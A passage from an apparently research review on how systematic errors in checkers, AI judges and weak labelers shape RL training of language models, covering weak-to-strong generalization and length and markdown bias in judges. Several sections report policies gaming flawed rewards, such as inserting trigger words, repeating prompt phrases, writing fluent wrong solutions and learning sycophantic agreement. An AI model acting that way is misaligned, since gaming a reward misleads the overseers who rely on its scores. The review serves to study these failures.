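| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases that accompany correct work spread along with it and lead to a plateau. A phrase that accompanies poor work is harmless if it is rare, because correct answers become dominant first. If it is common, training reinforces the poor work. The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt's instructions, and the model that learned to exploit it repeated those instructions over and over without answering.

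Gupta and Joshi summarize that the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage times initial frequency. Both factors matter, but their product doesn't rank the phrases by loss. The products for the four phrases are 0.033, 0.011, −0.008 and −0.017, and the third phrase has the smallest loss even though the fourth has the lowest product. The sign of the conditional advantage indicates what kind of damage to expect, and when it is negative, the initial frequency indicates whether to expect any.

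How reliably the error occurs also matters. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, the collapse was no longer complete, and Qwen's accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the error and training was close to normal. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a lower conditional advantage, but that measure depends on true correctness, not on how often the checker errs, so it can't explain the difference. The effect more likely depends on how the exploit's average reward compares with that of the policy's genuine attempts. At 50%, a made-up number earns an average reward of 0.5, which beats the average attempt when the policy is right 20% of the time, but not once it is right more than half the time. An exploit that always succeeds earns as much as a correct answer, so training doesn't push the policy away from it.

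The same flaw can harm one policy without affecting another. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the error involving that word had no effect on it. But the model collapsed under nearly every version of the near-miss checker, probably because it could already produce near misses without improving.

Occasional correct rewards help against some of these errors. When a correct checker was used on every tenth step, learning was delayed but no longer plateaued. Preventing the "python" collapse required a correct checker on every second step. In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Once every answer contains the trigger, the flawed checker rewards them all equally, so only the correct checker distinguishes between them.

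### Errors on outputs the policy rarely writes

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) is a theoretical study of reward errors in policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. It classifies errors by their effect on how quickly true reward rises.

The most familiar harmful error is a high reward for a bad output. Too high a reward for a mediocre output can also do harm, even if another output has a higher reward, because the policy may spend a long time producing the mediocre one before it finds something better. Too low a reward for a mediocre output can therefore help, by keeping the policy from spending that time. Shang and colleagues also identify benign errors. If an output's mistaken reward is below the policy's initial average, the policy generally won't learn to produce it more often, which does no harm unless the output was one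 of the best. This fits the mild effect of wrongful rejections in the arithmetic task, where the policy could still earn full reward by writing the correct answer in another form.

The other benign error is any wrong reward for an output that the initial policy almost never writes. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of outputs with wrong rewards, $\Delta$ the largest error among them, $B$ the length of the longest feature vector the policy uses to represent an output, and $T$ the amount of training. Shang and colleagues prove that if the initial probability of $\mathcal{Z}$ is at most

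$$\frac{2\delta}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}},$$

then at every moment up to $T$, the trained policy differs by at most $\delta$ in total variation distance from one trained on correct rewards. This means that the probabilities they give to any set of outputs differ by at most $\delta$. The proof relies on the fact that the size of an output's contribution to each update is proportional to its current probability. A rare output barely moves the parameters, so it stays rare.

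The guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. With $\Delta = B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the outputs must have a total probability below about one in a million at $T = 1$, and below one in 24 billion at $T = 2$, for the guarantee to hold. The theorem also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from a normalizing constant. It helps explain why a policy is less likely to exploit errors on rare outputs, but its thresholds should not be treated as safe limits for a real model.

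Policy gradient may take extremely long to learn to exploit an error on a rare output, even when the closed-form solution for the best policy under a KL penalty exploits it often. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy and a mistaken reward 1 point above that of every other output. The best policy produces it about 2% of the time with a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, and more than 99% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$. A rare flaw that looks harmless in a short training run can therefore matter in a longer one, or in best-of-n sampling with a large n.

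Policy gradient also favors whichever rewarded output is already more common. For two outputs with the same reward and a separate parameter for each, the log of the ratio between their probabilities changes at a rate of

$$(\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - V),$$

where $V$ is the average reward. Take a policy that gives a correct answer 20% of the time, an accepted wrong answer 5% of the time and a rejected answer otherwise. By the time 95% of its answers earn a reward, the accepted wrong answer's share of the rewarded answers has fallen from 20% to 4%. If the accepted wrong answer starts at 30% instead of 5%, its share rises from 60% to 73%. The closed-form solution would leave both shares unchanged.

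### Mistakes that pay on every prompt

The phrase "reason step by" took over from an initial frequency of only 12.8%, even though correct answers started out at least as common. The last calculation doesn't explain this. One likely reason is that the phrase earns a reward on every problem, while the correct answer changes from problem to problem. A network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so the updates that reinforce the phrase add up.

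Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated this effect in a very small experiment in *Wrong the Same Way*. A network with about 100,000 parameters learned 64 single-digit multiplications, each with 100 possible answers. For every problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Each problem had its own accepted wrong answer in one condition, while all 64 shared the same one in another. The checker's error rate was identical in both.

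Before training, accepted wrong answers made up 12.8% of rewarded answers, averaged over problems. After training, they made up 2.5% if the checker accepted a different wrong answer on each problem and 16.0% if it accepted the same one on all 64. True accuracy was 97.4% and 84.0%, respectively. The shared error ended up more common because the checker never rejected it. An error accepted on only one problem still sometimes appears on the other 63, where the checker rejects it, and each rejection also makes it less likely on the problem where it is accepted. The difference between the conditions disappeared when every problem had its own copy of the network, with no shared parameters.

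Whether training increased the error above its starting level depended on the learning rate. The shared error averaged 16.0% in large part because one run reached 56%, and the median run ended slightly below its starting level. With a learning rate three times as high, the error increased sharply in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. The more robust result is that shared errors did better than isolated ones at every learning rate where training converged.

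The difference affects which errors are worth fixing. Li and colleagues built a checker with both kinds of error and compared two repairs that removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers. Removing the shared error gave a true accuracy of 98.7%, while removing the scattered errors gave 90.9%. The gap was 38 percentage points at the higher learning rate.

Sharing may also explain why some naturally occurring systematic errors do little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 programming tasks from MBPP, a public benchmark that checks each program with about three tests. These tests reliably accept certain wrong programs. A second group of models trained on the same tasks with about 100 tests each. After 400 steps, the weak tests had inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but on new tasks the two groups of Qwen models differed by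 only 0.2 points. Nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests contained real bugs, but their share did not grow during training, and the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs.

A missing test rewards a particular bug in a particular task, so the policy may have no general habit to learn. Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured how widely the model's mistakes were shared in Zhang's experiment. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model might find a more general exploit in the same tests.

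### Judges that accept convincing mistakes

A language model used as a judge is more likely than a set of unit tests to have a weakness that a policy can exploit on every prompt. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that readily accepted phrases typical of the start of a solution. Under training, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Against another judge, five of ten runs on a mathematics dataset collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. When researchers planted eight biases in a judge, however, policies exploited only six, after 68 to 478 training steps. They took longer to exploit the biases that had less to do with the task.

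In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) studied a subtler failure, in which the policy learns to write fluent wrong solutions. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems, using rewards from judges that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Each judge's threshold was set so that it initially accepted 80% of correct solutions. In one accepted wrong solution, every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41. The table shows the results for the smaller policy.

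| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted, start | Wrong solutions accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |

The policy's accuracy was 33% before training and 32% after equally long training on true answers. The judges' rewards therefore caused the large drops, but the lack of improvement in the first row can't be attributed to them. The larger policy gained 5.4 points from training on true answers, while no judge clearly improved its accuracy.

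Here, a judge's initial error rate predicts fairly well how many wrong solutions it ends up accepting. These judges probably share a tendency to accept plausible work and differ mainly in how strong that tendency is. In the arithmetic experiments, the planted errors differed in kind, so their rates were not comparable. Size alone is a less reliable predictor. Within each family the larger judge was harder to fool, but the OLMo judge with 7 billion parameters ended up accepting more wrong solutions than the Qwen judge with 3 billion. The study covers only one task and small models. A KL penalty might have slowed the exploitation, but training did not use one.

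### From checked answers to preference labels

Wrongful rejection has a mild effect when a checker scores each answer separately, but it can do more harm in comparisons, where a bias against a feature is also a bias towards its absence. A checker that rejects displayed formulas gives a correct answer containing one a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the wrong answer never beats it. A labeler with the same bias can rank a wrong answer without a formula higher. For example, if the correct answer is worth 1 point more but the labeler deducts 2 points for its formula, the labeler chooses the wrong answer 73% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model.

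Wrongful acceptance carries over differently too. A checker that accepts every answer with "Certainly" has nothing more to give once the word is there, so accuracy stalls. A labeler that adds a bonus $\lambda$ for a feature $f$ still prefers the better of two responses that both have it, so quality can keep rising. For small differences in reward, the earlier covariance formula gives the change in average true reward as approximately

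$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}(r^*) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(f, r^*)\Big).$$

The covariance plays the same role here as the conditional advantage. If the feature tends to accompany good responses, the bias initially helps. If it tends to accompany bad ones, the bias reduces the improvement, and quality falls once the second term outweighs the first. Suppose $f$ has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.5 with true reward. If true reward also has a standard deviation of 1, a bonus of 0.2 reduces the improvement by only 10%, and quality falls only if the bonus exceeds 2. But if the responses are nearly equal in quality, so that true reward has a standard deviation of 0.1, any bonus above 0.2 makes the policy worse from the start.

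### Shifts that cancel in a comparison

Because comparisons depend only on differences in reward, a systematic error that affects both responses equally has no effect on a preference label, even if the error is large or varies from prompt to prompt. For example, a judge that overrates all medical answers by the same amount still orders two answers to the same medical question correctly. GRPO also removes this kind of error, because it subtracts the mean reward for the prompt. The error no longer cancels when scores reach the scale's maximum. On a scale from 1 to 10, a judge that is 2 points too generous gives a 10 both to a response that deserves 8 and to one that deserves 10. The error also doesn't cancel in pass-or-fail judgments, where a lenient judge gives wrong answers the same reward as right ones.

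*Beyond Binary Preferences* tested a different kind of shift. Its labels have seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and its reward model learns the reward difference at which each level begins. In some runs, the researchers moved between 25% and 100% of the labels by one level. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. The random relabeling described earlier lowered accuracy much more, to 53.2% when every label was replaced, which is close to guessing.

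The one-level shift, which the paper calls systematic, moved each label up or down with equal probability, so it favored no type of response. It also never reversed a preference; at most, it turned a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference. The result shows that a reward model can learn despite imprecise judgments of how much better a response is, but not that a directional bias, such as always moving the label towards the longer response, is harmless.

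## Does a stronger model copy the systematic errors of a weaker labeler?

Developers may use a small, cheap model to label data for a larger one, or train a model on tasks that no available labeler can judge reliably. In both cases the labeler is less capable than the model that learns from it, the student. The student can still end up more accurate than its labels, an effect that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, named and measured with models from the GPT-4 family. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on the result. To estimate the best accuracy the larger model could reach, they also fine-tuned it on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

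$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{labeler}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{labeler}},$$

where each term is an accuracy. On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when the labeler was roughly as capable as GPT-2. On the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10%.

The student can improve on its labels because pretraining has already taught it much of what the task requires, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task to perform. Whether it also copies the labeler's errors depends on whether those errors follow a pattern. A student can fit random errors only by memorizing individual examples. But a weak model's consistent errors may follow a simple rule, such as accepting any answer that repeats words from the question, and a student that learns this rule fits the labels better than one that answers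 correctly. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, plain training on a weak model's labels should produce a perfect copy of that model.

### Equally accurate labels with different errors

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested this argument with linear probes, simple classifiers fitted to a model's internal activations. They recorded a mid-sized model's activations on SciQ, a set of science questions. Each weak labeler used only the first few activation features, while its student used those and more, so it could reproduce the labeler's answers exactly. The labelers learned from 10,000 correctly labeled examples, then labeled another 13,000.

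With these fully imitable errors, students were hardly more accurate than their labelers. They agreed with the labelers on test questions much more often than the labelers were right, which means they had copied errors. The researchers then randomly flipped some of the correct labels to match each weak labeler's accuracy. Students trained on these labels became far more accurate than the labels. To combine random and systematic errors, the researchers added random flips to the answers of a labeler that used 300 features. A student with all the features reached roughly the accuracy that labeler had before the flips, but not much more.

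Label accuracy alone is a poor guide to a student's accuracy because it doesn't separate random errors from systematic ones. Suppose a labeler is right on 80% of examples and 10% of its labels are then flipped at random. The resulting labels are $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$ accurate. A student that averages out the flips and copies everything else reaches 80%. If random flips alone had lowered the accuracy to 74%, the same student could approach the accuracy it would reach with correct labels.

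Burns and colleagues also compared six sets of labels with the same error rate on ordinary language tasks. A weak model produced one set. They made the other five by flipping correct labels at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, on the examples where a strong model was least confident, or on those where it was most confidently right. The share of the gap that students recovered varied widely between the sets. Students trained on the weak model's labels often improved at first and later began to copy its errors. Students began copying errors much sooner when the wrong labels were on the longest prompts. With random flips, accuracy often kept rising throughout training.

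Adding random noise to a weak model's labels made the labels harder to imitate early in training, but the students trained on them ended up no more accurate.

### Which errors a student can represent

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, give an exact formula for a simple case. A student fits $d$ coefficients by least squares to $n$ numerical labels. The labeler's own coefficients are wrong by a fixed amount $\delta$, and its labels also contain random noise with variance $\tau^2$. If the features are normally distributed with covariance $\Sigma$, the student's expected squared error is

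$$\delta^\top \Sigma\, \delta + \frac{\tau^2 d}{n-d-1}.$$

The first term comes from the systematic error and doesn't depend on $n$. With $d = 100$, $\tau^2 = 1$ and a first term of 0.05, the total error is 0.15 for 1,101 labels, most of it due to noise. For 100,101 labels it is 0.051, almost all of it systematic. Sudjianto and Burakov saw a similar limit when they predicted which of 231,521 credit card complaints would end in monetary relief. A student trained on another model's probabilities had the same decision cost as that model, while a student trained on the actual outcomes reduced the cost by a further 8%.

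The student may not inherit all of the systematic error. If its features are fixed and can't express part of $\delta$, that part acts as additional noise, and its effect shrinks as the number of labels grows. An error that depends on the content of a response can therefore act as random error for one student and systematic error for another.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) uses the same idea to compare labelers. In one example, two groups of labelers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The groups differ only in whether their largest errors lie in a direction the student can represent. In a simulation, the rank correlation between a labeler's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. The theory covers linear students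 and the simulation uses constructed data, so it remains unclear how well accuracy predicts a labeler's value in practice.

Other theories also distinguish variation that a student can average out from errors that it can't. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the student is more likely to beat the labeler when it comes close to the labeler's average prediction. Matching the average removes variation around it but not an error in the average itself. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a student can filter out much of a labeler's noise but is also limited by whatever the labeler is structurally unable to represent. Moniri and Hassani (2025) are more optimistic in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their nonlinear model, the student learns the easy features of a task from the labeler and relies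 on its own pretraining for hard features that the labeler can't capture.

### When the labeler relies on a shortcut

A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the training data but isn't part of the task. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, waterbirds usually appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. A model trained on these photographs may learn to recognize the background instead of the bird, and then make mistakes on the minority with an unusual background. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied whether a stronger student inherits this shortcut.

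In their theory, the student improves on the labeler if it has enough labels and minority examples make up the same share of its data as of the labeler's training data. If the shares differ, the student can do worse than the labeler even with unlimited labels. For example, if minority examples make up 40% of the labeler's training data but 10% of the student's, the student does not improve on the labeler when minority and majority examples are far enough apart in the labeler's representation. The student's advantage also shrinks as its representation becomes more similar to the labeler's. This suggests that an AI labeler from the student's own model family may be a poor choice, although the study did not test language models.

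Experiments on four image datasets supported the theory. When the labelers had learned from data with few or no minority examples, students outperformed them if the students' data had the same imbalance. The improvement shrank as the students' data became more balanced. This is likely because a biased labeler errs most often on minority examples, so adding more of them adds more wrong labels that follow the shortcut. The length balancing described earlier differs because it balanced which response won, not just which examples the labeler received.

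After the first round of training, the researchers retrained each student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that reduces the penalty for confidently disagreeing with a label. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons and did not require identifying the minority examples. Like the loss-based filters discussed earlier, the method can fail if the student has already adopted the labeler's shortcut.

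### Does more strength help or hurt?

A stronger student is more likely to know the right answer, but it may also be better at modeling the labeler's mistakes. Both can happen in the same training run. Suppose a labeler is right on 70% of examples, and the student agrees with 90% of its correct labels and 60% of its wrong ones. The student loses 7 points of accuracy on the correct labels and gains 12 on the wrong ones, so it is 75% accurate even though it has copied most of the labeler's errors.

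Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with the labeler's errors than smaller ones did. Larger students had more capacity to imitate those errors, but in these experiments their greater knowledge outweighed it. Adding a loss that rewards confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels, strengthened this effect. With the weakest labeler and the largest student, the added loss raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

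The result may depend on the weak labeler's errors being hard to imitate. To make imitation trivial, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to each prompt that presented the weak labeler's answer as someone's opinion and asked for the model's own. Students then recovered only 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. The confidence loss raised this to 4.6%, which varied widely between tasks, compared with about 80% on the original tasks. On ChatGPT's preference data, students much larger than their labelers often became less accurate before finishing one pass through the labels.

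A bias towards length or warmth is probably closer to the easily imitated case. A small model's reasoning mistakes may depend on quirks that a larger model doesn't share, but any capable model can represent how long or how friendly a response is. The student also can't use its knowledge of the world to correct the bias, because the labels are its evidence of how long people want responses to be. A stronger student should therefore help more with factual mistakes than with stylistic biases. No experiment described here has tested this prediction directly.

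### A more accurate reward model with the same bias

In classification, a student that is more accurate than its labeler has clearly improved, but in preference training it may still have inherited the labeler's bias. The labeler described earlier counts length a fifth as much as quality and is right on 94% of pairs. Flipping 20% of its labels at random lowers their accuracy to 76%. A student that averages out the flips reaches 94%, which closes almost three quarters of the gap to perfect accuracy. But it still counts length a fifth as much as quality, so a policy trained on its scores will learn to write longer responses.

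Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on preference labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion. On new pairs from the same dataset, the student was more accurate than its labeler in all six settings with Llama models but only three of six with Qwen models. These improvements often carried over poorly to other datasets, where students trained in the usual way fell 6.4 points short of the ceiling on average. The researchers attribute only 1.2 of those points to the weak labels. Most of the shortfall remained when the labels were correct, so it isn't evidence that the students copied the labelers' errors.

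A penalty that kept the student's internal representations close to their pretrained state reduced the loss attributed to weak labels to 0.2 points. This is consistent with the idea that training on weak labels can overwrite useful knowledge. The main results measure how accurately reward models rank existing responses, not how a policy behaves after training on their scores.

A strong model makes some errors that it did not copy from its weak labeler. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) looked for pairs on which the strong model was confidently wrong while the weak model was close to undecided. It tested four training pipelines, some with supervised fine-tuning and some with reinforcement learning, on two preference datasets. These errors were most strongly associated with the variance of the strong model's scores. This may be partly automatic,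 because a model with more widely spread scores has more chances to be confidently wrong.

### Refining demonstrations instead of optimizing preferences

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) extended the comparison to generated text, using a small language model to simulate an unreliable supervisor. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on correct demonstrations and used its answers to new prompts as unreliable demonstrations. They trained another copy to choose between two answers by comparing correct demonstrations with the poorer outputs of a partly trained model, then used its choices as preference labels. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries, and following instructions while refusing unsafe ones. The supervisors had 2 or 7 billion parameters and the students 7 or 70 billion.

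Students trained by supervised fine-tuning on the unreliable demonstrations did better than the supervisor on every task, but much worse than students trained on correct demonstrations. Several further rounds of DPO on the unreliable comparisons added little or nothing, and sometimes lowered performance. On the mathematics task, DPO with perfect comparisons did improve the same student.

Ye and colleagues trace the failure to the KL penalty. With perfect comparisons, a low $\beta$ gave the largest gains, because the student had learned many errors from its demonstrations and needed to change a lot. With unreliable comparisons, a low $\beta$ led to overoptimization, and a $\beta$ high enough to prevent it left the student almost unchanged. They note that errors in this setting tend to be systematic, but they don't compare these errors with random flips at the same rate. Random flips can also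 cause overoptimization once a reward model has learned them, so the experiment doesn't establish that systematic errors caused the failure.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to improve the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it has not seen, so that it can't repeat memorized answers.
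3. Ask the unreliable supervisor to choose between each new answer and the existing demonstration.
4. Replace demonstrations that lose, up to 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the choices in which the supervisor is most confident.
5. Fine-tune a new model from the original pretrained one on the revised dataset, and repeat.

Refinement beat DPO in all four combinations of task and models, though it improved on the first fine-tuned model by less than 10 percentage points in each. Replacing demonstrations without using the comparisons made the student worse. Restarting from the pretrained model lets the student change a lot without carrying over errors from the previous round.

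Refinement also worked when people labeled the data under time limits. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations, and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain a random forest (a machine learning method), described a natural forest, and another worker later replaced that answer with the model's correct explanation. After two rounds, refinement again did better than DPO. However, GPT-4o judged the results, and its ratings may have reflected the style of the model-written replacements as well as their content.

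The method should correct some consistent errors better than others. A supervisor that makes mistakes when it writes solutions may still rate a better one higher. But a supervisor that favors long answers will replace short demonstrations with longer ones, and the next model will learn from the longer ones. The same supervisor also produces both halves of the data, so the two models can learn the same mistakes. Ye and colleagues measured overall performance, not biases of this kind.

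### Describing the evaluator during training

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to train a model to attribute systematic errors to the evaluator. They argue that pretrained models can ignore some errors because correct behavior is the simplest explanation of the feedback. But agreeing with the user is also a simple rule, and if it earns many rewards, training encourages the model to learn it. Their method adds a description of the evaluator to each training prompt, so the model can learn to agree when the prompt describes an evaluator who likes agreement, instead of always agreeing. After training, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator.

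In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on political texts with a strong or moderate progressive or conservative slant. They included the slant in the descriptions and requested an unbiased perspective in the test prompts. In the second, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Accepting a wrong answer earned a reward $s$ between 0.5 and 1.5, while rejecting it earned 1. The model received a description of how suggestible the evaluator was, and in the test it was given an evaluator described as not suggestible at all. As a control, the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that they no longer matched the feedback.

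| | Before training | No description | Shuffled descriptions | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness on political topics | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Wrongful agreement on additions | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy on additions | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

The shuffled controls show that the benefit came from matching the descriptions to the feedback, not from adding text to the prompt. In the political experiment, correct descriptions undid a little under half the damage from the slanted data, and the model remained less even-handed than before training. The grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the training texts, which could have influenced the scores. Results on the additions varied greatly between runs. Six of nine models learned to follow the description, and the other three remained sycophantic.

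The addition experiment is also easier than correcting an error that affects every label, because some evaluators in the training data rewarded the right behavior and the model had to extend that behavior to a stricter evaluator. If $s$ is evenly spread over its range, accepting a wrong answer earns an average reward of 1, the same as rejecting it, so training without descriptions does not favor rejection. With correct descriptions, the model could learn that rejecting earns more reward whenever $s$ is below 1.

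To apply the method to an AI labeler, a developer would need accurate descriptions of the labeler's biases, and those biases would have to vary somewhat across the data. The developer could create this variation by using several labelers with different known preferences. With a single labeler, the description would be the same in every prompt, and it would again be impossible to distinguish a bias from real quality using the labels alone.

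## How can one tell which kind of error an AI labeler makes?

Evaluations of AI labelers usually report how often the labeler disagrees with people. Gao and colleagues collected these rates from earlier studies. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions with human preference labels, the labelers disagreed with people on 15% to 34% of comparisons. The rate was 22% for summaries of Reddit posts, about 28% to 30% for Anthropic's assistant dialogues and about 41% for Meta's data on helpfulness and safety. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges released between 2024 and 2026 and found that they disagreed with people on 15% to 21% of the MT-Bench comparisons in which people had a clear preference.

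### What a disagreement rate mixes together

The rate at which an AI labeler disagrees with people reflects the labeler's mistakes, people's mistakes and real differences in taste. Suppose the labeler is wrong on 10% of pairs and the human labels are wrong on 20%, independently. The two then disagree on $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 26\%$ of pairs, even though the labeler is more accurate. If they instead make the same mistakes, for example because both favor long answers, they never disagree. If 70% of people prefer one answer, a labeler that always picks it disagrees with a randomly chosen person 30% of the time.

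The results of Norman and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement between AI judges and people on MT-Bench doesn't come from the judges' errors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B disagreed with people about equally often there (15% and 16%), but on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, they were wrong on 4% and 34% of items respectively. Gao and colleagues cite an error rate of 19% to 37% for human crowd workers on MT-Bench.

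Estimates of the noise in whole datasets are even harder to interpret. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the samples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in Anthropic's HH and 48% in SHP, which is based on Reddit votes. Flagged labels are suspicious but not necessarily wrong. The paper's reward models score responses one at a time, so a good response that lost to a better one may look mislabeled, which could inflate the figures for datasets that record only which response won. Cleanlab also misses a consistent bias that the model has learned, because the model's predictions agree with the biased labels. UltraFeedback's low figure is therefore compatible with a strong bias in its GPT-4 labels.

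None of these rates shows which kind of error a labeler makes. Labelers A, B and C from the first section all disagree with the correct labels on 20% of pairs. Norman and colleagues recommend Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, but kappa is 0.6 for all three.

### Comparing error rates across a feature

With trusted labels, one can split the pairs by a feature and compare the labeler's error rates. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, proposed this measure for length:

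$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{people prefer the shorter}) - P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{people prefer the longer}).$$

A positive value of this measure means that the labeler errs towards longer responses. On conversations from the HH dataset, the measure was 0.33 for GPT-4 and 0.43 for GPT-3.5. Those models are now obsolete, but *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) applies the same measure to judges of answers about images.

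The measure works as intended for labeler A, which scores 0, and labeler B, which scores 0.40. Labeler C also scores 0 if the longer response is better in half of its close pairs. But if the shorter response is better in 300 of those 400 pairs, C errs on 30% of all pairs where the shorter response is better and 10% of those where the longer one is. It then scores 0.20 even though it has no preference for length. Comparing only pairs of similar difficulty would avoid this misleading result.

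If longer and shorter responses win equally often, random mistakes in the human labels raise both error rates by amounts that cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. The measure does not detect mistakes that people and the labeler share, because it counts only the labeler's disagreements with the human labels.

Saito and colleagues point out that their measure divides pairs into just two groups and ignores how much the lengths differ. A labeler could be accurate when the lengths differ greatly and inaccurate when they are similar, or the reverse, and still score zero. They recommend plotting agreement against the difference in length.

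A simpler comparison counts how often the judge and people choose the longer response. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, finds that GPT-4o-mini favors longer responses by 11.3 points more than people do and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more, while Qwen2.5-7B favors them by 1.9 points less. With this measure, random errors can look like a length bias. When people rated relevance in Hindi, they chose the longer response 85.6% of the time. A judge that matched them except for random errors on 20% of pairs would choose it only 71.4% of the time and seem to favor shorter responses by 14 points. Random errors may also explain why the average bias in *PRIMEAPE* rises from 4.7 to 6.5 points when three low-validity judges are left out.

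Splitting the pairs by a feature also can't show that the labeler responds to that feature, rather than to something that goes along with it. Long answers tend to contain more information, and *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* finds that its judges often favor the more informative answer even when it is wrong about the image. The judges were right on more than 65% of pairs when informativeness was misleading in 32% of them, but did only slightly better than guessing when the researchers raised that share to 50%. A test for length would pick up part of this bias and make it look like a preference for long answers.

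### Editing one feature at a time

Changing one feature while holding the content fixed gives better evidence of cause. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had a language model expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. The score is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer version minus the share where it chose the shorter one. A similar test compared plain text with the same content in markdown, the notation for headings, lists and bold text.

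| Judge | Preference for padding | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of the padding score can be as large as 0.14, so the two negative values could easily be due to chance. As a control, Soumik cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so they can recognize when extra length is useful.

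An AI labeler's preference counts as an error only if people don't share it. Two people who judged 30 of the markdown pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is large, but the human figure comes from only two annotators.

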